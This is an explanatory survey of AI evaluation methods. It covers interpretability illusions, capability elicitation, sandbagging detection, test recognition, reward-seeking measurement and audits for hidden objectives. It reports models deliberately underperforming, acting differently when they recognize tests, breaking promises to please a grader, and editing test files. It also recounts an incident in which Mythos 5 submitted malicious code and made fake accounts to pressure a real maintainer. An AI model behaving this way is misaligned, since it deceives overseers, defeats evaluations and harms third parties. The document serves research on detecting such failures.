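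Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly defend sparse autoencoders. They matched features to the tags on posts from question-and-answer forums and kept only features that also scored well on a measure of their effect on the model's output. The selected features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Because the method keeps only the 50 best matches in a forum, the result shows that some features steer well, but not that every concept a developer might choose has a feature that does.

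### Effects that ordinary computation lacks

Even a swap that works exactly as predicted can give the wrong account of a model. Return to the unread copy $a_2$, and add a number $c$ that is zero on every ordinary input. Later layers would respond to $c$ if it changed:

$$y = a_1 + 2c.$$

The pair $(a_2, c)$ is $(-1, 0)$ for a false statement and $(1, 0)$ for a true one. If we replace the false statement's component along the direction halfway between $a_2$ and $c$ with the true statement's, both numbers increase by 1, giving $(0, 1)$. The output rises from −1 to 1, just as it would if the model read $x$ from this direction. But on ordinary inputs neither $a_2$ nor $c$ affects the answer. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that interventions can activate dormant pathways like this one and produce an "interpretability illusion".

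A more basic difficulty is that several explanations may pass the same test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for all the explanations of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A program can compute this as, for example, "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". When both inputs are 1, the first program's intermediate results are both 1 and the second's are both 0, so the two programs describe different computations inside the network.

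Méloux and colleagues first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is deleted. They found 85 circuits and, on average, 536 consistent ways to interpret each one's neurons as logical steps. They then started from two candidate programs instead and looked for groups of neurons that matched the programs' intermediate results. They tested each match by checking whether swapping values between inputs had the same effect in the network as in the program. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each program.

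As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

These networks are tiny, and a function of two binary inputs leaves little to test. Many of the explanations may also be close variants, such as the same steps assigned to different neurons. But the two programs are different, and a perfect score on the swapping test was not enough to tell which one was correct. Choosing the smallest circuit also left more than one explanation.

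### Maps that do the computing

The swapping test is part of a wider theory called causal abstraction. Under this theory, a network implements an algorithm if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values so that intervening on the activations has the same effect as intervening on the matching values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task counts as implementing essentially any algorithm for it. The proof assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that for each output every layer has some activation that could produce it, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

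A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose a layer only copies two binary inputs, $A$ and $B$, and later layers compute their exclusive-or, written $A \oplus B$. Someone claims that the layer has already computed the answer, and offers the map

$$(A, B) \mapsto (A \oplus B,\ B).$$

To test the claim, swap the first coordinate for its value $z$ from another input. Reversing the map gives the activations $(z \oplus B,\ B)$. The later layers then compute

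$$(z \oplus B) \oplus B = z,$$

which is the other input's answer, as the claim predicts. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, though the layer has computed nothing. The map did the work, just as a probe with too much capacity can learn a task by itself.

Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". They took an algorithm that checks the order of the names and trained flexible maps to align it with models of up to 410 million parameters. The maps achieved perfect scores on the swapping test even in untrained models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with small trained models that could not do the task.

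### Narrowing the explanations

One reply is to allow only linear maps, which can't produce the false match above because exclusive-or is not a linear function of $A$ and $B$. In the largest language model Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after training, roughly in step with the model's own ability. They find this suggestive but say they can't use it to formally justify preferring linear maps. The restriction is an identifying assumption. There is good evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a search limited to linear maps could miss them. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

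Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorized its examples. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the test used names that weren't in the training data. Such tests can't rule out every false match, because some maps, like the one in the exclusive-or example, work on all possible inputs. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out and to pass several kinds of test.

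Researchers may also not need a unique explanation. In reply to Makelov's warning, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued in part that an explanation from distributed alignment search is still useful if researchers can use it to predict and control behavior. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable as long as researchers state what the explanation is for. A developer who wants fewer flipped answers can measure the effect of removing a direction without knowing the algorithm behind it. By the test for safe use, the remaining explanations need to give the same predictions only for the effects that matter to the developer.

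That agreement may not hold outside the conditions of the experiment. Suppose later layers read $a_1$ when the prompt is in English and $a_2$ when it is in French. Every intervention on English prompts will support the explanation that the model ignores $a_2$, and a developer whose users all write in English can rely on it. But an auditor who concludes from the same experiments that removing $a_1$ eliminates a behavior will be wrong about French prompts, because later layers read $a_2$ there.

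## Capability inferred from test scores

Before releasing an AI system, developers and governments test it for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They usually find a low score reassuring, although the test covers only one set of conditions and the decision to release the system depends on what it could do under others.

### The best score within reach

Elicitation includes the prompts, tools, computing budgets and fine-tuning that evaluators use to draw out a model's best performance. Let $E$ be a stated set of such methods, and let $S(M,e)$ be the average score of model $M$ under method $e$. The model's capability relative to $E$ is

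$$C_E(M) = \max_{e \in E} S(M,e).$$

*Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about a testing configuration. The set of elicitation methods $E$ also needs limits, because if it includes unlimited training, almost any model is capable of almost anything.

Suppose an evaluator tries three prompts and gets scores of 20, 35 and 30 percent. Apart from sampling error, the model's capability is at least 35 percent, provided it didn't find the answers online or memorize them. The scores don't rule out any higher capability, because a model that can do no better and a model that would score 100 percent with a calculator could both have produced them. The identified set therefore runs from 35 to 100 percent.

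To get an upper bound, the evaluator has to assume that the untried methods would add at most some amount $\delta$. If $T$ is the set of methods tried so far, then

$$\max_{e \in T} S(M,e) \;\le\; C_E(M) \;\le\; \max_{e \in T} S(M,e) + \delta.$$

Setting $\delta = 5$ assumes that the search comes within five points of the model's capability, which puts that capability between 35 and 40 percent. A new method that reached 60 percent would refute this identifying assumption, but ten more failed prompts would not confirm it. The best support comes from running the same search on models whose capability the evaluator already knows and checking that it comes within five points. That evidence applies to the new model only if it responds to elicitation as those models did.

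### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that controls a model's tools and memory. The standard harness let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep, while the other preserved its internal reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard one.

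The lower score is a good forecast of how GPT-6 Astra would do on similar games with the standard harness. It's also useful for comparing models, because that harness gives them all the same minimal interface, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. But it badly underestimates how well the model will do for a customer who uses the other harness. The same thing happened with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model solved all six levels of one game with the two settings enabled, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

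A model's score can also depend on its computing budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave models far more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) than published tests usually allow (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. The gains varied widely between models. On a software benchmark and a medical one, larger budgets added only 0.3 points.

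Newer models generally scored higher at large token budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate their capability more than that of older models. On a test of command-line tasks, all six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a lower bound because other tools or ways of using the tokens might produce higher scores.

A model also got credit if any of its submissions was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added about 25 points when the model learned after each one whether it was correct, and about 9 when it didn't. The score with feedback is relevant to users who will also have it, such as programmers with automatic tests, but not to someone asking an open research question.

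### A reason to score badly

In the cases so far, scores were low because evaluators hadn't found the right method. With sandbagging, the model itself may be the cause, because it deliberately underperforms. Trying more methods makes success more likely with an ordinary model, but if the model is sandbagging, every method may fail for the same reason. Many failures can then provide little more evidence than one.

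Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, worked out when a rational agent would hold back during testing. Their simulated agent gets more reward for more dangerous actions, and an evaluator scores the danger of each action over 50 tests. If the total reaches a threshold, the evaluator shuts the agent down. Otherwise the agent runs unsupervised for a further period. Its most dangerous action scores 78.4 points on average and its safest 2.4. With a threshold of 200, taking the most dangerous action every time would get the agent shut down after about three tests. If it survives, taking that action for 100 unsupervised steps would earn it about 7,840 points. The best plan is therefore to choose mostly the safest action during the tests.

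With a threshold of 1,000, the agent took its favorite action for the first five to ten tests and then became careful. Dyer and colleagues used this model to build a statistical test that tries to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence using only the sequence of scores. The method relies on the agent knowing the threshold and planning around it. An agent that held back evenly throughout could look much like an incompetent one.

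Another difficulty, as *Propensities Please* (2026) points out, is that sandbagging is measured relative to a capability that may be unknown. The paper's experiment avoids this by taking harmless questions that the model has already answered correctly, presenting them as a stand-in for a dangerous-capability test, and checking whether the model does worse. A large drop can't be due to inability, but the method only works for abilities that the model has already shown.

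*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that behavioral tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but not that it lacks one. If an examiner holds up colored cards, an examinee who can't tell red from green must respond to both in the same way, and an examiner who sees the difference will eventually notice. But an examinee who sees more colors than the examiner can answer like someone who sees fewer, and the answers will contain no trace of the difference. An evaluator can therefore conclude that a model lacks an ability only by assuming that the model is cooperating.

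Mahran's proof assumes the examinee can produce any pattern of answers that its perception permits. But working out how a weaker model would answer is a separate skill, and a real model may do it badly. Researchers can test whether an auditor could catch a good imitation.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five language models and choose the tests. A blue team then had to say which models were sandbagging, without knowing how the red team had made them. Two of the models scored lower than they could on at least one test, which the red team could verify because it knew conditions under which they did better. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team could compare each model with a small model it knew was benign.

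In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes for deception. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table gives the probability the team assigned to each model being a sandbagger.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
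| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign small model made to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release. To win, the team had to rate a sandbagger at least 90 percent likely to be sandbagging, so its figures probably exaggerate its confidence.

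Transcripts were little help because Cedar made the kinds of mistakes that a real weaker model makes. Yew was a copy of the blue team's benign reference model, padded to look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size, so its ordinary failures looked suspicious. Changing the prompt didn't separate the groups either. Some benign models improved more than Cedar, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task.

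The deception probes did better. Their scores were clearly higher for Cedar on many tests. But they also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and they failed to detect Oak's sandbagging. The blue team couldn't determine what the probes were measuring, so it gave them little weight.

These results partly reflect how hard the red team tried. In an easier practice round, the benign models had no odd habits and one sandbagger made obviously intentional errors. The blue team caught that sandbagger and raised no false alarms.

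### What one demonstration recovers

The blue team's most effective method was to fine-tune the suspect model many times over on one transcript of a stronger model solving a test problem, then keep the version that scored highest. With this method, Cedar scored higher than it had under the conditions known to the red team. The blue team ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, but a later check showed that it would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points.

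Benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the reference model gained 10 on reasoning problems. The gain on a test can be written as

$$\text{gain} = w + u + t,$$

where $w$ is ability that the model was withholding, $u$ is ability that ordinary prompting had failed to draw out, and $t$ is what the training taught. Oak was withholding only 13 points, so about 22 of its 35 came from the other two terms. Baobab was withholding nothing, so all 10 of its points did. An auditor sees only the total, and a gain of 10 points fits a sandbagger as well as a benign model.

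In tic-tac-toe, the opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win or draw every game by repeating the moves in the demonstration. Teaching raised most models' scores to nearly 100 percent, whether or not they had been holding back.

A developer who wants to know what a model can do needs the sum $w + u$, but not each term separately. If outsiders could do the same training, $t$ counts as well. An auditor checking whether the model is hiding something needs $w$ alone. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even though it can't reliably detect sandbagging.

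The auditors also checked whether training a model on one test raised its scores on others. It did for Cedar, but also for the benign reference model. Oak sandbagged selectively, and training it on other tests did not change its hacking score.

### Eliciting and teaching

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes eliciting as making behavior that a model can already reach more likely, and teaching as expanding what the model can reach. Imitation of examples and reinforcement learning can both elicit and teach. What counts as within reach also depends on how many attempts a user can make. Most users can get a solution that a model writes once in 20 attempts, but not one that it writes once in a million.

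Accuracy before and after training doesn't show which has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much usable information a model absorbs from its training examples. Let $\ell_i$ be the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on it, in bits, and let $L$ be the trained model's average loss on new examples. The measure is

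$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - nL.$$

Suppose two models start out guessing on a yes-or-no task, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both are perfect after 100 examples. The first works out the task from one example and makes no further errors, so it has absorbed 1 bit. The second improves steadily, with an average loss of 0.5 bits over the 100 examples, so it has absorbed 50 bits. The first model probably had the skill already, while the second probably learned it from the examples.

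A single example can be enough because it shows the model which of its skills to use. The question "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4" or for "a simple addition problem", and one example answer shows which is wanted. But learning the required answer format also takes bits, and the total depends on the training procedure. A low total can also mean that the task was easy to teach, as with tic-tac-toe. The measure can't distinguish $w$ from $u$, because one example may be enough to bring out either a skill that the model is hiding or one that nobody has asked for in the right way.

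Success on these test models may not fully carry over to other models. Taylor and colleagues used only ten models across both rounds, and warn that abilities may be harder to elicit from models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Such a model might also perform well wherever it recognizes training and keep underperforming elsewhere. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that recovering an ability from a test model is weak evidence for the method if that ability is easy to elicit.

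Researchers built a test model that looks for security flaws in code and withholds those that a weaker overseer would miss. The model kept withholding them through repeated prompting and, to a lesser degree, through training on unrelated material. The researchers also checked that the right answers still appeared in its private reasoning, because if the model had lost the knowledge, a failure to recover it would not show whether the method works.

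### Adding noise

Other tests check for hidden ability without teaching the model anything. In 2024, Cameron Tice and colleagues proposed making small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. These changes should only lower an ordinary model's score, but they raise the score of a model that is hiding ability if they disrupt the underperformance before they damage the skill.

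Taylor and colleagues tested adding noise as a way to detect sandbagging after their game. They divided the best score at any noise level by the score without noise. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. At those ratios, a score of 40 percent would rise to about 44 with sandbagging and 42 without it. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to classify a single model. Because the ratio uses the best of several results, luck alone tends to push it above 1. The ratio was typically about 2 in models that were simply told to underperform, so success with those models was a poor guide to the harder cases.

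### Scoring below chance

Clinicians use two-choice questions to detect faked memory loss. A patient who remembers nothing should get about half of 100 questions right, and has less than a 0.2% chance of getting 35 or fewer right. Someone who scores that low has probably recognized the right answers and avoided them. But few fakers score that low, so a score near chance doesn't rule out faking.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when told to underperform, using 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. None scored significantly below the chance level of 10 percent in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58 percent of the time, and its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E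 was correct.

When Cacioli asked for the least likely answer instead, the two models that had ignored the request to do badly scored well below chance, as low as 2.4 percent, so they could avoid right answers. A follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options to test whether the preference was for the letters or for the answers they labelled.

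Larger models can behave differently. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a set fraction of their ability. Both stayed above 90 percent when asked for 60 percent of it, but fell to 1.2 percent when asked for 20 or 30 percent. Let $p_c$ be the share of questions whose correct answer is letter $c$, and $q_c$ the share of the time a model picks that letter. If its choices are unrelated to the correct answers, its expected score is

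$$\sum_c p_c q_c \;\ge\; \min_c p_c,$$

which is about a quarter here. A score of 1.2 percent is therefore strong evidence that the models used the right answers in order to avoid them. It isn't proof of any motive, since both were following an instruction. A score above the floor proves nothing, because a model that wants to avoid detection can simply get enough questions right.

### Comparing errors with a weaker model's

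A model that is really weaker should fail mainly on hard questions and make the mistakes that weak models make. Gan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a model to score lower and comparing it with a naturally weaker model from the same family. When the two had the same overall accuracy on multiple-choice reasoning questions, the fine-tuned model solved 41 percent of the hardest third and the weaker model solved 15 percent. The fine-tuned model also chose the same letter for 46 percent of its answers, compared with 27 percent for the weaker model's most common letter.

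These differences appeared only in the totals. Two people who sorted individual mistakes into types found the same mix in both models. Gan and colleagues also show that someone who knew about the letter check could weaken it. On tasks that required writing structured commands for software tools, the lowered model's errors closely matched the weaker model's even without attempts to evade detection.

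The comparison assumes that sandbagging leaves a pattern that real weakness doesn't, and Cedar shows that this assumption can be false. The comparison also needs a suitable weaker model as a reference. A new model trained mostly on code might solve hard programming problems but fail easy history questions, and so differ from every available reference model without sandbagging.

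## Goals inferred from behavior under evaluation

Once evaluators know what a model can do, they still need to find out what it will try to do. They usually infer its goal from its behavior in tests, but that behavior can mislead them.

A simple case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues described agents that had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents often ignored it and ran to the right end of the level. They still jumped over obstacles skillfully, so they had kept their abilities but were using them for an unintended goal. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization.

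"Reach the coin" and "go right" lead to the same moves and earn the same reward in every training level, so a million more levels of the same kind would leave both goals in the identified set. Levels with the coin in the middle separate them. This test worked because the researchers had thought of the rival goal and could make the two goals conflict, and because the agents could not detect that they were in a test. Someone auditing a language model may not have thought of the rival goal or be able to create such a conflict, and the model may be able to detect the test.

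### A model that can recognize a test

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states the problem as a theorem. Let $\theta$ be a possible goal, and let $h$ be the history, everything the evaluator and the model have exchanged so far. Let $z$ be any information the model has about whether it is being tested, such as the style of the prompt. The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid h, z)$ gives the probability of each action $a$.

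The theorem assumes that the evaluator observes the model's behavior on only a finite set of histories and that some possible goals lead to policies that depend on $z$. It also assumes that two different goals, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, lead to the same behavior on every tested history but different behavior elsewhere. Therefore, no test on those histories can tell the two goals apart.

To prove this, write out the probability of a transcript $T$ with $m$ replies. Let $q(T)$ be the probability that the evaluator sends the messages in $T$, given the model's replies, and let $w(z)$ be the probability that the test gives the model the information $z$. If $a_k$ is the model's $k$-th reply and $h_k$ is everything exchanged before it, then

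$$P_\theta(T) = q(T) \sum_z w(z) \prod_{k=1}^{m} \pi_\theta(a_k \mid h_k, z).$$

Only the last factor involves the goal, and it is the same for $\theta$ and $\theta'$ on every tested history. Both goals therefore produce the same distribution of transcripts.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption that two goals agree in every test. The two CoinRun goals satisfy this assumption, although the agents couldn't recognize a test. If any policy is possible, such a pair of goals always exists, because a finite test leaves some history untried. But the two goals might then differ only in how the model responds to one bizarre prompt, which would rarely matter.

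An auditor can often put an upper bound on a model's rate of misbehavior without identifying its goal. Suppose the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will face in use, and the model can't recognize them. If it misbehaves in 1 percent of real situations, it will misbehave in about 10 of 1,000 tests. The tests don't provide this bound if the model can recognize them, because it could behave well in all 1,000 and misbehave in every real situation.

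Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on this difference. Let $R$ be the setting, test or real use, with each equally likely. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the model's observations $Z$ reveal about the setting. If $V$ is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action, then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

Suppose a model has only one clue to whether it is being tested or in real use, and the clue is right 55 percent of the time. The mutual information between the clue and the setting is then about 0.005, so misbehavior can be at most 10 percentage points more common in real use than in tests. If the clue is right 90 percent of the time, the limit rises to 86 points, which rules out very little.

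In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a field of lava. Guardrails mark the safe bridge in every test layout but in only half of the later ones. An agent that takes a shortcut whenever the guardrails are missing failed in 0.008 percent of test episodes and 48 percent of later ones. The corresponding rates for an agent that always avoids lava were 0.009 and 0.024 percent. Removing the guardrails from some tests would expose the first agent, but only an auditor who suspected that the guardrails mattered would think to remove them. Santos-Grueiro also shows with a small language model that perfect behavior in a test can leave the model's behavior elsewhere undetermined.

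Some current models recognize tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through simulated hacking exercises. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. Anthropic's Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, but when the researchers later asked about the purpose of the exercise, it identified an alignment test in 45 percent of its answers. A model's written reasoning can therefore understate what it is able to recognize, so it gives only a minimum for $I(Z;R)$, and an auditor needs a maximum to use the limit.

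Models can also mistake real use for a test. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76 percent of its real internal traffic. A model that does recognize a test may still behave as it would outside it. The theorem shows that hidden differences are possible but does not show that they are common.

### Teaching models opposite beliefs

To tell which of two goals a language model has, researchers need a situation in which the goals conflict and the model doesn't suspect it is being tested. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) creates such conflicts to look for reward-seeking, a goal that training may encourage. During training, a grader scores a model's outputs. A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers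 want, this model behaves the same as one trying to serve them.

The researchers changed what the models believed about the grader by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents might describe a grader that gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks. They never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't simply imitate behavior it has read about. Putting the same information in the prompt would be easier, but the model might disbelieve it or recognize that it is being tested.

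A single new belief is not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may start using them because it infers that users like them too, and early experiments showed this kind of inference. Højmark and colleagues therefore taught each copy of a model two conflicting preferences. One copy learned that the grader wants double quotes and users want single quotes, and another copy learned the reverse. If the first copy uses double quotes at a rate $R_1$ and the second at a rate $R_2$, the measure is

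$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive value means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users', and a negative value means the reverse. A model that uses double quotes out of habit, regardless of what the grader or users prefer, scores zero.

They first tried the measure on three models, each trained to please a different target: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader when the two conflicted. It had leaned further toward the grader before this training, so the training did move it toward users. The measure therefore seems more reliable for tracking changes in a model than for determining whom it favors.

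The main experiment used four checkpoints, saved at successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three questions of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favor over each of the other three grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later checkpoints are simply better at learning from documents.

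Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. In each condition, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
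|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. Comparing the two conditions largely removes that effect.

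Models trained by Redwood Research, a safety organization, provided an independent check. They had learned to cheat on programming tasks by editing the files that tested their code. On one coding-style question, the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version that cheated shifted by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 to 15 points.

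These results are strong evidence that the late o3 checkpoint responds to its beliefs about the grader, at least on these tasks. They don't show whether it wants high scores for their own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. The results come from fine-tuned copies, so they describe the original model only if fine-tuning on the documents changed only the intended beliefs. A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model might not have recalled the documents during the task. The upward trend comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. A more capable model might also notice that someone had planted the belief.

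### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise in a simulated network, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm.

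Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". It may have attacked because it wrongly believed they were part of the exercise, or it may have been willing to attack real people and used the word as an excuse. The transcript fits both explanations, just as Alice's call in the poker hand fits several combinations of wants and beliefs.

Järviniemi and colleagues tried to separate the explanations by changing the information given to the model. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. The model continued its task from the edited summary while another program simulated the internet.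 Separately, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer.

If the attack depended on a mistaken belief, correcting the belief should have made the model attack less often. After about four additions of information about the victim, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But the information had no detectable effect on its behavior, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

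This is strong evidence against a simple mistake if the model's answer to a direct question reveals the belief that guides it while it works, but it may not. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often argued that the project was part of the exercise because it had instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers keep such instructions. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect, on indirect evidence, that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that let them finish their tasks. If so, the model's goal shapes its stated beliefs, so those beliefs aren't independent evidence about the goal.

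The gap between the models' answers and their behavior also depended on how the question was worded. Six of seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap. The replays were in fact simulations, so a model that suspected this had some reason to think nobody would be hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded GPT-6 Astra from the main comparison for this reason, but think the problem was too small in Mythos 5 to undermine their main findings.

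They also used 100 new simulated scenarios to test whether the behavior was specific to this incident. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
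| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 looks more reassuring, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment test. Their lower attack rates could come from better goals or from better recognition of tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine which.

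### Finding a planted objective

Auditors who can look beyond behavior may be able to rule out more explanations. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models favor, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included examining the model's internal features, prompting it in unusual ways and searching the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

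One unsuccessful team is weak evidence about the value of access, since the teams may also have differed in skill or luck. The training data were also unusually informative, because they included documents about the errors the model had learned to exploit. Højmark and colleagues note that Marks and colleagues had used such documents to teach the model what reward models prefer. If a goal emerged by accident during reinforcement learning, the training data might not describe it. Auditors would then depend more on internal evidence, such as deception probes, which may not measure what their designers intended.

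### Recovering a language model's reward

Inverse reinforcement learning might reveal what a language model's training rewarded even when the auditor has no record of it. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, applied it to models trained to avoid toxic text. They collected outputs from each model before and after this training and treated the later output in each pair as the preferred one. They then fitted a reward

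$$R(o) = \theta \cdot h(o),$$

where $h(o)$ is a list of numbers that an existing language model computes from output $o$, and $\theta$ is a list of weights. If $d$ is the preferred output's list minus the other's, each pair requires $\theta \cdot d \ge 0$. Many different weights meet all of these requirements.

To narrow them down, Patel and colleagues concentrate on "failures", which are pairs that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. For these they require a margin,

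$$\theta \cdot d \ge M,$$

with $M$ greater than zero. They prove that this always leaves a smaller set of possible weights, and conclude that it makes the reward less ambiguous.

The proof establishes less than this suggests. Suppose some weights put the preferred output ahead by 0.1 in a difficult pair, and the required margin is 1. The margin excludes these weights, but it allows the same weights multiplied by ten, which rank every output in the same order. So if the difficult pairs were already in the data, the margin rules out only rankings that treat a difficult pair as tied. The margin can still affect which reward the training finds, particularly because the method penalizes large weights in the part of the reward fitted to failures, but this effect comes from the method, not from the model's behavior.

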